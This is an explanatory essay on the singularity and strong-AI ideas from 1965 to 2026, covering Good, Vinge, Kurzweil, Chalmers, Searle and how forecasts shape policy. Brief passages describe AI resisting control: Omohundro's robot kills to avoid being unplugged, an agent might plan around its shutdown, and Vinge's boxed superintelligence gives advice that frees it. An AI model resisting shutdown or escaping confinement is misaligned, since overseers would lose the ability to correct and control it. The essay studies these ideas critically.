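# How the ideas of a technological singularity and strong AI shape expectations and policy arguments

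## What the terms mean and how their influence is studied

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what takes intelligence in people. Some writers use "strong AI" to mean a computer that has a mind, while others use it to mean a computer that matches human ability in every area. Both ideas began with a handful of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists in the second half of the twentieth century, when AI was a small academic field. The ideas spread beyond that field, and between 1965 and 2026 politicians, executives and researchers drew on them, or argued against them, in a British review of research funding, a European proposal on the legal status of robots, surveys of experts, open letters, a commercial contract and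 a dispute at the United Nations.

People who take the ideas seriously regard them as forecasts that it would be reckless to ignore, because if machines may soon outthink their makers, it matters a great deal whether governments prepare in time. Critics answer that the forecasts are too vague to test, and that they draw attention and money towards imaginary machines and away from the companies that sell real ones. The dispute is partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about how talk about AI already affects budgets, laws and careers. Researchers can study those effects without knowing how the forecasts will turn out.

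### Five ideas that writers run together

Three other terms recur alongside strong AI and the singularity, and writers often use all five interchangeably.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ on how much "most" covers, how reliably the system must perform, and whether it must learn new kinds of work by itself. These differences can move a forecast by decades. The first trap for policymakers listed in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* is that AGI is a contested term, and people can wrongly appear to agree because they all use it.

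Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in machine ability. Theorists think it would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones.

The singularity is a vaguer term. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped to popularise it, explained in an interview titled *Kurzweil, Ray* that it is a metaphor from physics: it is hard to see past a sufficiently deep change in human history, just as nobody can see past the event horizon of a black hole. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so that human intelligence would grow along with artificial intelligence. Other writers left out this merger. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) cites Kurzweil for a hypothetical point at which the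 growth of AI becomes uncontrollable, which is much more alarming than his account in the interview.

None of these ideas guarantees another. AGI could arrive and then improve slowly if each gain takes more research than the last. Superintelligence could result from decades of ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also stop while people were still able to follow and control what the machines did, in which case there would be no singularity. Showing that AI systems now do part of AI research therefore provides evidence about self-improvement, but the predicted consequences still need a separate argument.

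### Strong AI, from having a mind to doing everything

The American philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its original meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished it from weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and that its program also explains how people understand things. His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, even when the story left the answer unstated, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions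 about a story. By following the rules, he passes back answers that look just like a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would still understand no Chinese, even though he had done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

According to one reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this does not refute it, since one head might house two sets of processes, only one of which understands Chinese, and philosophers still debate the matter.

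For public argument, the important point about the Chinese room is that it puts no limit on what a machine can do, since Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. He accepted that machines can think, because he counted the brain as a machine, but he denied that running a program is enough to make a machine think.

By 2005 the term "strong AI" had acquired another meaning. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a digest of a piece in *Forbes*, gives Kurzweil's definition, "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". In a longer passage that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reproduces, Kurzweil contrasts strong AI with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds people at specific tasks such as routing telephone calls or landing aircraft. Narrow AI in this sense is a product, whereas Searle's weak AI was a research method. Kurzweil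 also offered a new kind of evidence, based on the speed and price of computers. He reckoned that ten quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L computer then managed, would provide a functional equivalent of the whole brain, and that this much computing would cost $1,000 by around 2020. Such figures are relevant to what a machine might do, but they don't address Searle's question, because a faster computer is still running a program.

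Later writers often use Searle's term with Kurzweil's meaning. Bory and colleagues credit Searle with the distinction between strong and weak AI, but define strong AI as the replication of all human intellectual functions. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) combines both meanings in one definition, which requires AGI to learn autonomously, think abstractly, and have consciousness and emotions.

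A machine could meet one definition without meeting the other. If Searle is right, a computer that did every office job might understand none of the work. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog, which would have a mind but a narrow range of abilities, and might not understand language. People may have obligations to a computer that has a mind. One that can do most human work puts wages, security and the balance of power at stake, whether or not it feels anything. A minister who hears that strong AI is close should therefore ask which definition the speaker is using.

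### Studying forecasts as things people use

Sociologists of technology have developed several ways of studying what a picture of the future does in the present.

The sociology of expectations studies how people make and use forecasts in the present to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) urged researchers to adopt this approach by looking at the future rather than into it. Promises matter most where nobody has a product yet, because investors then have little else to go on. Brown and Michael developed the approach by studying xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissues and organs into people, using documents from at least two decades, interviews with specialists and focus groups with members of the public. Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex applies it to AGI, examining how US national newspapers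 make AGI look urgent and inevitable and how this affects public deliberation.

Brown and Michael also caution against confusing a representation of the future with its effect. Many technologies that their backers announced as breakthroughs came to nothing. People also tend to redefine what they once expected so that it fits what happened. For the history of AI, a text from 1965 or 1973 is therefore better evidence of what its writer expected than anything the writer said about it thirty years later.

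A sociotechnical imaginary is a publicly shared and institutionally backed picture of a desirable future that technology is to bring about. It is broader than a single forecast. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in 2009, and *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, traces how it began with national science projects and national identity and became more comprehensive in 2015. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes a loop in which governments use an imagined future to justify new spending on science, then point to the resulting advances as proof that they are responsible stewards of the public good. An imaginary is harder to hold to account than a policy agenda because it is less explicit and less tied to any one issue.

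Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, for example, reads two essays from late 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, as efforts by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to construct an imaginary around AGI. The concept fits imperfectly, because a chief executive's essay is not yet a shared picture of the future. Barkett also draws on the idea of a "vanguard vision", the future that a small leading group promotes before a wider public takes it up. The concept of an imaginary also suits hopes about AI better than fears, because it concerns desirable futures, while warnings of human extinction are as much a part of the subject as promises are.

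A performative expectation is a forecast that changes what people do, and so changes how likely it is to come true. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction by the chip pioneer Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes Moore as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", but also asks whether chips would have improved at that rate anyway. Showing that any forecast made a difference requires some idea of what would have happened without it. This is even harder for warnings, because a forecast of disaster can frighten people into preventing it, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the warning worked or was wrong.

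### Strong and weak AI narratives

To study an idea's influence, one first has to sort out what people said about it. Bory and colleagues, who study media and communication, divide narratives about AI into strong and weak. Strong AI narratives, such as claims that a chatbot has become sentient or that the singularity is coming, describe AI as having humanlike or superhuman faculties. Weak AI narratives describe what particular existing systems do. They think weak narratives, despite the name, matter more to the people who use the technology or have to live with it.

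Both sides of this division appear in fiction and in factual writing. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022) is a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance much like those already in use, while news reports sometimes describe real chatbots as if they were people. Both sides also appear in public talk and in the private ideas people use to make sense of a machine in front of them.

Their main example is the case of Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who was testing LaMDA for Google in 2022. LaMDA was a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and Lemoine's job was to find discriminatory or hateful output before release. After many long conversations with the model, he became convinced that it was sentient, and he wrote to his colleagues that it wanted people to hear it and respect it as a person. Google rejected the claim. Lemoine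 then published the conversations in breach of his confidentiality agreement, *The Washington Post* ran the story in June, and Google fired him. The story spread widely even though scientists and AI companies disputed his claim.

Lemoine compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics, and on leaving he asked his colleagues to take care of it. He did not say that it could do everything a person can. Bory and colleagues see in the comparison a blurring of strong and weak AI, and an implied forecast that strong AI only needs time, because children grow up. On a plainer reading, Lemoine was claiming that LaMDA had a mind, which is strong AI in Searle's sense, but not that it had the breadth of ability that Kurzweil's sense requires. The category of strong AI narratives includes both senses, along with superintelligence and the singularity, so it is useful for a first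 sorting of the material but not for identifying what a given speaker believed.

The episode's influence is also unclear. Bory and colleagues hold that it shaped how the public imagines AI, and that it served as a kind of advertisement for Google, since a program that could fool one of the company's own engineers had to be impressive. Both suggestions are plausible, but the article is conceptual and presents no data analysis. Bory and colleagues similarly find that policy documents use grand language about AI in their framing, while the actual rules deal with narrow systems.

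The framework relies partly on the claim that all existing AI systems are domain-specific and therefore weak, which has become harder to defend. Bory and colleagues made this claim in 2024 and added that strong AI had only ever been material for science fiction. Rehak repeated the claim about existing systems in 2025, noting that a chess program cannot generate images and an image generator cannot carry out a regression analysis. Rehak also counted language models as domain-specific, arguing that they may give an answer in any field, but that it takes a lot of knowledge of the context to determine whether the answer is useful.

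The general-purpose models of late 2026 are not narrow in that sense. A single model can run the regression, write software, prove new theorems and work through a medical case. When set up as an agent that can work step by step with tools such as a web browser and a command line, it often finishes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that existing AI is narrow was already doubtful in 2024, when Bory and colleagues themselves noted that professionals were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a wide range of tasks at work. The claim still holds in part, since the new systems are uneven and whether they amount to AGI depends on the definition. Their breadth also doesn't settle whether they have minds, because the man in Searle's Chinese room gave fluent answers without understanding the language. But a person who says that AI has wide abilities is no longer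 describing fiction. It is safer to use "strong" for statements about humanlike faculties and "weak" for statements about particular systems and their tasks, and to check each statement separately.

### Autonomy, and the people behind the machine

The more a system can do, the more natural it is to describe it as the one acting. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) objected to this habit well before current AI agents existed, and criticized the way researchers and journalists talk on two grounds.

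The first is about the word "autonomy". To an engineer, a program is more autonomous if it decides what to do while running, based on the conditions around it and without human intervention. Suppose a program buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria. If two companies tie, a version that picks the first alphabetically or chooses at random is more autonomous than one that asks its owner. By the same standard, a garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer. According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the public understands autonomy in the human sense, as free will, interests of one's own, and the capacity to keep or break a moral rule. Autonomous machines then sound like machines that will put their own interests first.

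Johnson and Verdicchio give examples of specialists writing this way, but no survey or experiment on how people understand the word. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, for instance, described a chess-playing robot that becomes a killer when someone tries to unplug it, "out of the drive for self-protection". They see this as a metaphor taken literally. When they wrote, anything like self-protection in a robot would have come from instructions that people gave it. They thought Omohundro's robot would need a radically different kind of computing, and nobody knew whether that was possible.

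Their second charge is "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people and institutions that make an AI system do what it does. A military drone's software is only one part of such a system. Officers decide when to launch the drone, and they monitor it and change its instructions. Its strike counts as an act of war only because of what governments are and how they regard one another. When a writer leaves these people out, the machine seems to have come about without human decisions. Rehak gives the everyday example "AI takes jobs", which leaves out the managers who decide that cutting jobs would be profitable.

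Much of the argument is about blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had illustrated what he called a "responsibility gap" with a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, then runs into a child. He thought nobody was responsible because the accident could not have been foreseen. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog a reason to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

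That is persuasive about responsibility, but they also draw a conclusion about control, which is harder to defend for the agents of 2026. They argue that fear of uncontrollable machines is misdirected because a robot can do only what its program and hardware allow. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may take an unpredictable path across the floor but will never climb the wall. The premise is still true, but it is much less reassuring when the machine is an agent with a command line and a network connection, which can write and run a program that no designer had in mind. Nor does Omohundro's argument require the machine to have human feelings. A system that plans towards a goal may work out that a shutdown would keep it from the goal, and plan around the shutdown, though whether real systems do this has to be tested. People can be fully responsible for a machine they do not control, because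 whoever gave the agent its command line remains answerable for that decision even when the results are a surprise.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case from 1965 to December 2026, different as a mathematician's essay is from a quarrel among governments.

1. What did people claim? This includes which of the five ideas they had in mind, in what sense, and by what date if they gave one.
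2. Who or what, in their account, acts? It may be the machine, its makers, a government, or "progress" with nobody in particular behind it.
3. What policy did they ask for? A request that the state do nothing, or wait, counts as a policy.
4. What evidence is there that the idea made a difference?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, and much writing on AI narratives skips it. A politician's mention of superintelligence shortly before a vote is weak evidence, since the vote might have gone the same way without it. A contract clause that depends on a definition of AGI is much stronger evidence, as is a budget cut that officials explained at the time. The best evidence would be a comparison with a similar decision made without the idea in mind, but such comparisons are rare.

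## The singularity argument from Good to Kurzweil, 1965 to 2005

The word "singularity" entered this subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. History seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for example because its value becomes infinite.

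Ulam gave his conversation with von Neumann a single sentence. He did not date it, make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", or mention thinking machines. He wrote of progress without saying who was driving it, and he reported no request for any policy. Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that afterwards von Neumann thought a new calamity, which never came, was extremely likely and almost immediate.

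### Good and the last invention

In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how machines might get so far ahead.

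Good first made the case in 1959 and presented it to general readers in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. His guess for the date was 1978.

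In this version, people build the machine, teach it and set it to work, and it gives political and economic advice, partly to deal with the unemployment and overpopulation it has caused. Good's preferred policy was to end up with only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He was partly joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but he was seriously worried about rival machines.

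*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

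In Good's 1965 account, people build one ultraintelligent machine and then leave invention to it, including the job of controlling it. As Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote Good's line about the last invention often omit its ending, which requires the machine to be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. They also tend to omit the opening sentence, which contains Good's policy of building the machine soon. Barrat connects this urgency with the Cold War and with Good's experience of computers that had helped to win a war.

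Good later reversed himself. In a biographical note written in 1998 for a computing society award, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat obtained the note from Good's former assistant. Good's argument for an explosion had not changed, so that argument alone evidently doesn't settle whether to hurry or to stop.

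Good's 1965 paper had little influence when it came out. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that it went largely unappreciated, although Good was an eminent academic. It became famous later, mostly outside universities.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea in a magazine column in 1983. He gave the idea its best-known form ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, not the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

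Vinge listed four ways the singularity might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, he gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

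In Vinge's account, competition between people starts the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If the singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. He illustrated this strong political claim with a fictional ban from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* rather than a real attempt to restrict a technology. He was equally doubtful that the machine could be confined. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. He argued that built-in safety rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour.

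Vinge asked only that researchers recognize that work on networks and on the links between people and computers could also lead to superhuman intelligence. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He had hoped this route would be safer because people would take part in it, but admitted he could not show that it was.

Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented the singularity as a promise. He starts from the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress is exponential because people use each generation of technology to build the next. His singularity is essentially a merger of people with their machines, in which human intelligence becomes increasingly non-biological and trillions of times more powerful. According to the book's jacket, hunger, poverty and pollution will end, and technology will be able to solve even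 death. Kurzweil predicts that a machine will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045.

In Kurzweil's account, humans become the superhuman intelligence rather than losing their place to it, as they do in Vinge's. But Kurzweil also presents the change as beyond human control, and his book's jacket calls it an "inexorable evolutionary process". He gave a chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He opposed giving up whole fields of research, which he thought only a totalitarian state could enforce. He preferred to give up narrow, dangerous applications and to develop defences.

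There is better evidence that these writers won attention than that they changed decisions. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI, but this was a promotional quote for the cover of Kurzweil's book. Chalmers describes a discussion that took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. His own paper began as a talk at the institute's 2009 summit. By then the idea had an organisation, a conference and a readership, which later helped bring it into policy.

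### The argument as premises and as a growth law

Without the dates and the scenery, Good's argument runs as follows.

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a better machine than itself.
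4. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, and each one does what it is capable of.
5. Machine intelligence therefore explodes, and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The word "explodes" adds an assumption about the size and speed of the improvements that isn't in premises 1 to 4. A series of ever smaller improvements, each slower than the last, would satisfy all four. Premise 3 also has a gap. Good compared the machine with any one person, but large teams build computers, drawing on the work of thousands of others, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer and still not outdo the industry.

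A simple equation makes the missing part explicit. Let I stand for the ability of AI systems, measured by how good they are at improving AI, and let I equal 1 at the start. Suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^a

The left side is the speed at which ability grows. The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent a measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If c = 0.1, ability starts out growing at 10% a year whatever the exponent. After t years, ability is (1 + 0.05t)² when a = 0.5, e^(0.1t) when a = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) when a = 2.

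| Years from the start | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The percentage growth rate is c·I^(a−1). If doubling the ability of AI doubles the pace of research, and each unit of research always brings the same percentage gain, then a is 2 and the curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. If each further gain takes more research, a is lower. When a is 1, the growing difficulty cancels out the growing ability, and AI improves by a steady 10% a year. When a is 0.5, difficulty grows faster than ability, and growth slows to under 7% a year by the tenth year.

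Chalmers quotes a version of the case with an exponent of 2 from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, the next doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the following doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent.

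Small differences in the exponent are hard to see at first. With exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, ability after ten years would be about 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 times the starting level, yet only the curve with exponent 1.1 ever becomes infinite, at year 100. Researchers with a decade of good measurements could therefore be unable to distinguish an explosion from ordinary growth, even if they agreed on how to measure ability, which they don't. Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim in these terms, as a question about the returns on intelligence used to produce more intelligence.

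The equation also leaves out everything except intelligence. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and somebody has to collect or generate the data they use to train models. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research, unless it also reduced the number of experiments needed. Chip factories take years to build, however clever their designers. An editor of the volume in which Good's 1962 essay appeared made a similar point in a note, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to solve them.

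People who accept the premises of the singularity argument can still disagree about nearly everything that matters to a government. Growing evidence that AI speeds up AI research shows that there is some feedback. People disagree about how large the exponent of that feedback is, and how soon the need for experiments, computing power and data will hold the process back.

### Chalmers's careful version

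Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper to make opponents say which step of the argument they reject. He defined AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as artificial intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

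Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard an earlier version as a talk, complained on his blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers refused to define his three grades of AI, and that the premises held only if nothing got in the way. The published paper defines the grades. Its account of defeaters answers the second complaint only in part, because the argument could also fail without a defeater, for example if intelligence had an upper limit just above the human level.

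The defeaters also change what the argument implies for policy. Vinge concluded that laws could not stop the singularity, but Chalmers includes active prevention among the defeaters that might stop it and leaves open how likely that is.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. His case for the second premise relies on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to get better results. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, but human reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. He sets Searle's doubts aside by measuring intelligence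 purely by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

The third premise comes from Good, and Chalmers traces it to a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the crucial assumption and gives an example of how it might fail. A 10% gain in one generation might allow only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%, and there would be no explosion.

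His answer is that the thesis only has to hold long enough for ability to get from slightly above human level to far above it, and there is no particular reason to think humans are close to a limit. That is a fair answer to anyone who says superintelligence is impossible, but it helps little with timing. In the growth law, ability reaches 100 times its starting level with any of the three exponents, but it takes about ten years when a = 2, 46 years when a = 1 and 180 years when a = 0.5. A government could treat the slowest case like other long-run changes. In the fastest case, ability would rise from ten to 100 times its starting level in less than a year.

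### Must people understand the brain first?

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create an equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by then. They said progress in understanding the brain is slowed by a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more complicated they find it and the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough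 to simulate a bird in the air, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, which has a long chapter of replies to critics. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected more directly that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators, Chalmers suggested that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, so nobody would need a complete theory of the mind first.

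Chalmers has proved right on this point. Developers built the general-purpose models of late 2026 by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a scientific theory of human thought. Good partly anticipated this in 1965. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he too believed that its designers would need to understand more about the brain or about thought. Allen and Greaves may still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045. The complexity brake could also apply to AI research itself if each advance needs more specialised work than the last, which would be another reason to expect a low exponent.

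### Intelligence as more than one quantity

The growth law treats intelligence as a single number, but many psychologists and philosophers doubt that such a number exists. A person can be brilliant at chess and hopeless at judging character. There may be even less reason to expect a machine's abilities to improve together, and the abilities of 2026 models are very uneven.

Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. For instance, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build systems with more G than they have, G will grow explosively and H will rise with it.

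This rescues the argument but narrows its conclusion. Whether an explosion in programming skill would bring better medicine, better weapons or wiser government depends on how closely each is tied to programming, and Chalmers grants that this has to be argued case by case. He finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. Vinge and Kurzweil both tend to skip this step and go straight from predictions about software to predictions about society as a whole.

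The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other. Steady exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. So the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by a large difference in intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in one of 26 commentaries on the paper, objected that any measure people devise will be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

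The commentators were divided. By Chalmers's count, about four of the articles endorsed a singularity as likely, eleven leaned that way or discussed it with sympathy, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. The articles were all written for a symposium, so the counts don't measure expert opinion in general. Chalmers himself asked that, if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people think hard about it.

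### Is the singularity a religious idea?

Scholars of religion have asked why people find the singularity attractive. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies in which to live there. In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) describes a superhuman computer expected to solve all of humanity's problems while also ending the human era. He traces the cultural history of the associated images, such as the frontier and the horizon that nobody can see past.

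Kurzweil's book fits this religious reading well. He promises new bodies at will and an end to ageing, titles one section "The Singularity as Transcendence", and calls the last epoch of history "The Universe Wakes Up". Good also used religious language when he called the machine a *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage in ancient plays to resolve the plot. Vinge ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond human comprehension.

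The fit is poorer for Good and Vinge. Good's 1965 paper is mostly about how to build artificial neural circuits, and he wanted his machine because he feared for human survival, which has little to do with disgust at the body. Vinge offered no assurance of salvation and considered human extinction a real possibility. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) groups him with Kurzweil in a single vision of the last days. It defines the singularity as a benevolent merger of people and machines that critics mock as "the rapture of the geeks", which describes Kurzweil's view but not Vinge's.

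*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sums up the wording of the promise as a repeated pattern: the world is broken, the body is bound to die, the mind is trapped in matter, and technology will fix each of these. Such a claim is hard to check because it offers a remedy for a human longing but no mechanism. It also presents technology as acting without people, so readers have no reason to ask who will own it. Grba does ask this, and doubts that technology companies would share their gains with everyone.

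All this helps explain why the singularity drew a following and Good's paper, at first, did not, but it does not show that the idea is false. A prediction can resemble prophecy and still come true, and the exponent in the growth law does not depend on anyone's hopes. But if people would find the singularity attractive even on poor evidence, its popularity is weak evidence that it is coming. Likewise, the fact that its supporters sound like preachers is a poor reason to dismiss the argument.

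### The dates so far

Several of these predictions included dates. Good's date of 1978 passed without an intelligence explosion, as did the end of the twentieth century. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned both the estimate and the hardware argument it relied on.

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023. On a plain reading the forecast failed, because no computer then had superhuman intelligence in anything like the sense he meant, and nobody could plausibly say that the human era was about to end. In his abstract he promised only the "technological means" to create such intelligence, which a defender could stretch to cover the large language models of that spring, but he also expected the event itself within the thirty years. The same paper gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. Markoff (2016) cited that range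 in *The New York Times*, while noting that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Given what AI systems can do ten years after Markoff's article, greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 is no longer easy to dismiss, though the runaway that Vinge expected to follow it is a further prediction.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because its design had become too complex to automate, and nothing would ever "wake up". Individual processors did stop getting much faster around then, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip and total computing power kept rising. He included Searle's Chinese room among the arguments that might prove him wrong, which was a mistake, since Searle set no limit on what a machine can do. In a later talk that Brand summarises in *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still thought a singularity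 within a few decades was the most likely outcome.

Neither of Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, has arrived. The first looks far less eccentric than it did in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Whether a machine reaches human level in 2029 will depend partly on how that level is defined, as with AGI. The 2045 date also assumes that progress will keep accelerating for sixteen years after machines catch up with people. Success in 2029 would show that Kurzweil had judged progress up to that point well, but the size of the exponent would remain as uncertain as before.

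## Money that depended on general machine intelligence: the Lighthill report and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

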